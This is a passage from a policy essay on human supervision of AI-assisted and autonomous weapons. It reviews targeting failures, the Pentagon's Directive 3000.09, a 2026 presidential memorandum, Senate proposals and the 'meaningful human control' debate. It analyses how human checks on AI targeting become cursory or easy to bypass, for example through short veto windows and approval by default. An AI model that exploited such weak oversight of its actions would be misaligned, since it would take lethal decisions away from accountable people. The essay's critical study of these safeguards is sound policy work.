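| Lavender, as the officers described it | About 20 seconds | Little beyond the person's sex | Before the air strike |
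| Minab | Years on file, then a day or two of review | Current images, a website and the 2019 note | Before launch, and possibly in flight |

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software was likely to correct its label. The argument that another hour would have helped at Uruzgan is weaker. At Minab the military had years, and a warning that could have led to the school's removal from the list existed for more than six of them.

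The people deciding whether to fire often lacked useful evidence that others had. The analysts who saw children at Uruzgan could not call off the helicopters, and the analyst who noticed the school could not reach the targeting staff. The Tornado's crew was flying on a known mission, but the soldiers deciding whether to fire lacked the equipment to see the full air picture. In each case, people could still have stopped the attack shortly before launch, but they let it proceed because they believed the target was genuine.

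The Ukrainian pilot who marks a target has usually found and identified it, so he or she depends less on someone else's label. But if the link to the attacking drone fails, the pilot can't act on new evidence, even when a second drone circling overhead shows it.

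## What rules require of the human supervisor

In most of these cases, a person approved the attack, but American policy allows some weapons to choose and attack targets without anyone's approval. Where a person does approve, the policy sets no minimum for how long they must look or what they must see.

### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The main American rule is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It binds the armed forces but is not a law, so the Department of Defense can rewrite it without Congress. It classifies weapons by who selects the target.

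A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator intervention. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A weapon whose strikes a person can veto is therefore still autonomous. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is close to the one between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with management by consent on the semi-autonomous side and management by exception on the autonomous side. The definition also doesn't require that the operator be able to veto the first strike. A system that its operator could stop only after two of ten strikes could still qualify as supervised if the damage from those two was acceptable.

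In a semi-autonomous system, software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator chooses the targets. The directive sets no minimum effort for that choice, so an operator who accepts the software's label after two seconds has selected the target just as much as one who watched the video for ten minutes.

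An operator can also select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. The table applies these definitions to the truck with the rocket launcher. The last column shows whether senior officials would have to review the weapon before the armed forces could use it.

| Arrangement | Type of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone flags the truck and fires after the operator says yes | Semi-autonomous | No |
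| The operator marks the truck, the link fails and the drone homes in alone | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator approves an attack on one particular convoy of launchers | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone flags the truck and fires unless the operator says no | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The operator approves attacks on any launcher in an area for two hours | Autonomous | Yes |

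The directive covers only weapons. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters, as Maven did before the Minab strike, probably falls outside it if a separate crew launches the missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would extend the rules to the stage at which outdated intelligence can become target coordinates.

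### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's main requirement is that weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its glossary doesn't define this phrase, though it does define "operator", "failure" and "operating state".

In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that the appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances. It wrote that such judgment requires broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. On this reading, a commander who sends a drone to hunt launchers for two hours can exercise all the required judgment before the drone takes off.

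This flexibility is reasonable, since sailors under missile attack cannot take as long to decide as a Reaper crew watching a house. But a standard that adapts to every situation is hard to fail, and an inspector could not use it to decide whether a 15-second veto window is too short.

The rules require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Status feedback might have helped the Patriot officer who readied the launchers without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode.

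Status feedback, however, describes the machine rather than the target. The directive requires relevant personnel to be able to understand and audit the system's data sources, but it doesn't require the display to show the operator a competing label, the age of the intelligence or the time left to object. In the experiments, showing people the software's uncertainty was among the few measures that helped them reject bad advice.

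The weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to break off or request more input from the operator. A drone with a two-hour approval would have to do one or the other when the two hours ran out. The drone enforces this limit itself, so the limit still applies when jamming has cut the link. The limit doesn't account for changes within the approved period, such as a school bus driving into the area after 40 minutes.

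The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) explicitly prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft that lost contact from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule. Its definitions partly replace it, because a drone designed to pick new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and need the senior review. But that review can end in approval, whereas the 2012 rule banned the behaviour outright.

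The directive is meant to make "unintended engagements" less likely, but its definition of the term also has a gap. The definition covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose an operator approves a strike on a farm truck that the software has labelled a launcher. The operator meant to hit that vehicle but thought it was a launcher, so the definition could be read to include or exclude the strike. Under the narrower reading, the strike counts as intended because the operator approved it, even though the software misidentified the target.

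### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

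In the first round, these officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. In the second, they must verify that tests, including tests of the displays and the training, have demonstrated this. They could ask how many planted errors the operators caught, but the directive doesn't require that measure or set a pass mark.

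Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, which rules out weapons that aim at people but probably not weapons that shoot at crewed aircraft. Unlike the other exemption, the one for defending drones doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) that fired at an approaching jet to protect itself, with a fighter pilot able to veto the shot, might therefore need no senior review. The Air Force's promise that a human will decide on every weapon release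 by a CCA is stricter than the directive.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had needed the review in the seven years since the department created it. The exemptions evidently covered everything the armed forces had wanted up to then.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic warned that it could make these weapons easier to develop. Supporters interviewed by Breaking Defense welcomed much the same effect. They thought the new flowchart and working group would help developers through the process without imposing major new limits.

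*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that Pentagon AI projects, including some weapons, did not always adhere closely to the department's own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target-recognition software. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to comply with the department's AI principles, so a weapons project that ignores them may also violate the directive.

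### An overdue update

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and called for yearly reviews after that. Coverage of a congressional hearing two weeks after the deadline still treated the 2023 version as the current rule, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December.

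The memorandum criticises rival countries for paying little regard to human oversight, but its instructions for the update don't mention human judgment. The instructions call for AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also says AI systems should be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. Neither requirement calls for approval before an attack, and both are compatible with management by exception.

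Annual revision makes sense for technology that changes this quickly. It also gives the department a chance each year to loosen the rule, which Congress has never put into law.

### The Senate's proposal

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write human supervision of weapons into law in its draft of the defence bill for the 2027 financial year. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and would have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

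The bill would write the existing senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These provisions are usefully more specific than the directive. A repository of near misses would provide a count of the errors supervisors caught as well as those they let through. Such counts have seldom been available in past wars. Records of target selection would let investigators see why software labelled a truck as a launcher. The list covers the machine's side of the decision, but to judge the human check, investigators would also need to know which images the operator opened, when, and what else was on the screen.

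The bill also leaves important terms undefined. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. "Adequate" monitoring data could mean live video or a row of green status lights. A duty to allow supervision doesn't settle whether a drone may finish an attack after it loses contact.

Sen. Kelly's amendment would write the 2023 rules into law and so stop the Pentagon from abandoning them, but those rules already permit weapons that attack without individual approval. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, therefore overstate its effect when they suggest that it would override Trump's order by preventing the Pentagon from removing humans from the kill chain. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department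 to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The Pentagon's office for operational testing would handle part of the enforcement and would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to nine. In July the House of Representatives passed its own version by 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The two chambers have to agree on one text before it can become law. In September the watchdog group POGO described the bill as almost done, but no final version appears to have come out by early December, so the provisions could still change or disappear.

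The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which concerns scale, cost and speed of production and does not mention human oversight. The command is also seeking powers like those of a military service. Directive 3000.09 makes the services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for designing usable interfaces and certifying operators' training. If the new command starts to develop its own weapons, the department should assign it the same duties.

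### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners prefer a different standard, meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013 in response to the worry that a person might press a button without knowing or deciding anything.

Definitions vary in how much they require of the human supervisor. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) identified three components: people make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, they have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and the weapon has been properly tested with trained operators. Both men also helped write the American rules. Scharre, who comments on the revised directive in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), led the group that drafted the original, and Horowitz had the task of updating it in 2022.

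The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people behind it, such as whether civilians are present. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use the system, understood what it could do, and accepts moral responsibility for the outcome. By this test, a weapon could be under meaningful control even if nobody is watching it, and having an approve button does not guarantee an operator any control.

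Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and would allow them only where civilians are not present. It would also require that people be able to supervise these weapons effectively and intervene or switch them off in time.

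Britain's policy is closer to the American one. Its Ministry of Defence wrote in 2022 that weapons that identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's partners use three different formulas, all based on the same law of war.

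| Source | Approval for every attack? | Power to stop an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Required of supervised weapons; others need a way to deactivate functions |
| Senate committee's text | No | Yes |
| British policy | No | Depends on the context |
| Red Cross proposal | Not against military objects, but autonomous weapons could not target people | Yes, in time |

Even the strictest of these, the Red Cross proposal, would let a weapon attack some objects without individual approval. The American and rival standards therefore differ less than the slogans suggest when the target is a missile or a warship at sea. They differ most over attacks on people, where the Red Cross wants a ban and the United States relies on review and existing law.

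States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so one state can block a result. The Harvard clinic listed the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Britain among those resisting a new treaty in 2023. That year, states asked an expert group to draft elements of an agreement. The group's 2025 working text combined the terms "judgement" and "control", calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

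In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to five for further work towards an agreement, with the United States and Russia against. The expert group's mandate ran to a conference in November 2026. Any treaty or protocol would still need ratification, so no binding international rule specific to autonomous weapons was in force at the end of the year.

### Making the judgment in advance

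The disputes about wording reflect a disagreement about when people must exercise judgment. The American position allows commanders and designers to do so beforehand, when they have time to consult lawyers and test the software, unlike an operator facing a 15-second countdown. The law of war also places duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, as well as on whoever fires.

The weakness of this position is that a plan only predicts what will be in the area. Suppose a civilian vehicle that the software would mistake for a launcher enters the area once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one such vehicle is exposed to attack is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, during a two-hour approval and about 3% during a 20-minute approval.

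A single shorter approval carries much less risk, but six in a row bring the risk back to 18% unless the operator learns something new each time. A time limit therefore protects civilians only if operators look at the area again before they renew the approval. Judging targets in advance is easier to defend for things civilians don't have, such as warships, than for vehicles on a road.

### Judging each attack

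Others want a person to judge every attack as it happens. Whether a strike is lawful can depend on who has just entered the target area, which planners cannot know in advance. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. To comply, forces need a person or a machine watching the target.

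This position accounts for the possibility of change, but the experiments and wars give reasons to doubt that it works as intended. Airline pilots consented to flawed plans they could have refused, and Israeli officers described cursory Lavender approvals. A rule that requires an approval for each attack is easy to enforce because an inspector can count approvals, but the count doesn't measure their quality.

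"The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September 2026. She was speaking at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot write legislation. Oliverio reports the argument that followed, which was that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that a person who supervises several systems may not recognise a wrong recommendation before it does harm. Witnesses also warned that AI can shape a decision while leaving the individual formally responsible for it.

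Mysyshyn's objection counts against treating a button press as proof that a person judged the attack, but not against having a human in the decision. Those who want a person to judge each attack must also specify what that person needs to see and how much time they need, which would make some attacks impossible.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon is concerned about missing chances to attack. Its 2023 AI strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims, and its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its ways of working around what AI can now do. A mobile launcher may fire and leave within minutes. Against an enemy that doesn't wait for human approval, a side that has a person approve each shot may miss the launcher and then lose people to its rockets. Trump's memorandum also says that AI allows precise operations that do less harm to civilians.

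The strength of this argument depends on how much of the total time approval takes. Suppose a staff needs three hours to find a target and assign a weapon, and a commander then takes one minute to approve the strike. Approval is about 0.6% of the total time. If software cuts the first stage to four minutes, that minute is 20% of the total and begins to look like the bottleneck.

The check has not become any slower, and the force is still almost three hours faster than before. Commanders could use ten of the minutes they saved for a better check and strike after 15 minutes instead of five. The delay would not matter for a building, which will still be there, but a launcher may be gone by then. Commanders cannot choose to wait when the target is an incoming missile.

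The case for removing the human is therefore strong for missile defence, and the directive's exemptions already reflect this. For launchers and other moving targets, the trade-off depends on how many civilians use the same roads. The case is weak for fixed targets on a list. The Minab school had been on the map for years, and a one-day delay to compare satellite images would have done very little harm.

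Jamming strengthens the Pentagon's argument more than speed does, because even the fastest supervisor can't approve an attack over a broken link.

### Who answers for a wrong approval

Under American rules, people remain responsible. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The Senate's text uses stronger language, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Neither specifies how to divide responsibility between a supervisor who had eight seconds to decide and the people who set that limit.

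The supervisor is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. The Army board came close to blaming the Patriot officer in this way when it recommended a reprimand while also criticising the Army's training.

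Often nobody can be punished under criminal law for a mistaken strike. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an operator who honestly believed a false label had neither. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but this may not apply if the operator committed no crime. The state is still responsible for unlawful acts by its forces and can owe compensation, but it seldom identifies which decision was wrong.

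The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what some autonomous weapons do. His conclusion is less convincing for approve-or-deny systems, because people choose all the conditions that prevent the supervisor from exercising real control. People working in offices, with time to think, set the length of the veto window, assign several drones to one supervisor and decide that no response counts as approval.

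Blame for a wrong strike depends heavily on what those people knew. If testers report that operators finish only 53% of their checks within 15 seconds, as in the earlier example, a commander who adopts a 15-second window anyway knows that almost half of all attacks will go ahead unchecked. That commander is more to blame for a wrong strike than the operator who ran out of time. If nobody ran the test, the commander can claim not to have known. A rule requiring forces to measure how often supervisors finish their checks, and to keep the results, would make that excuse much harder to use.
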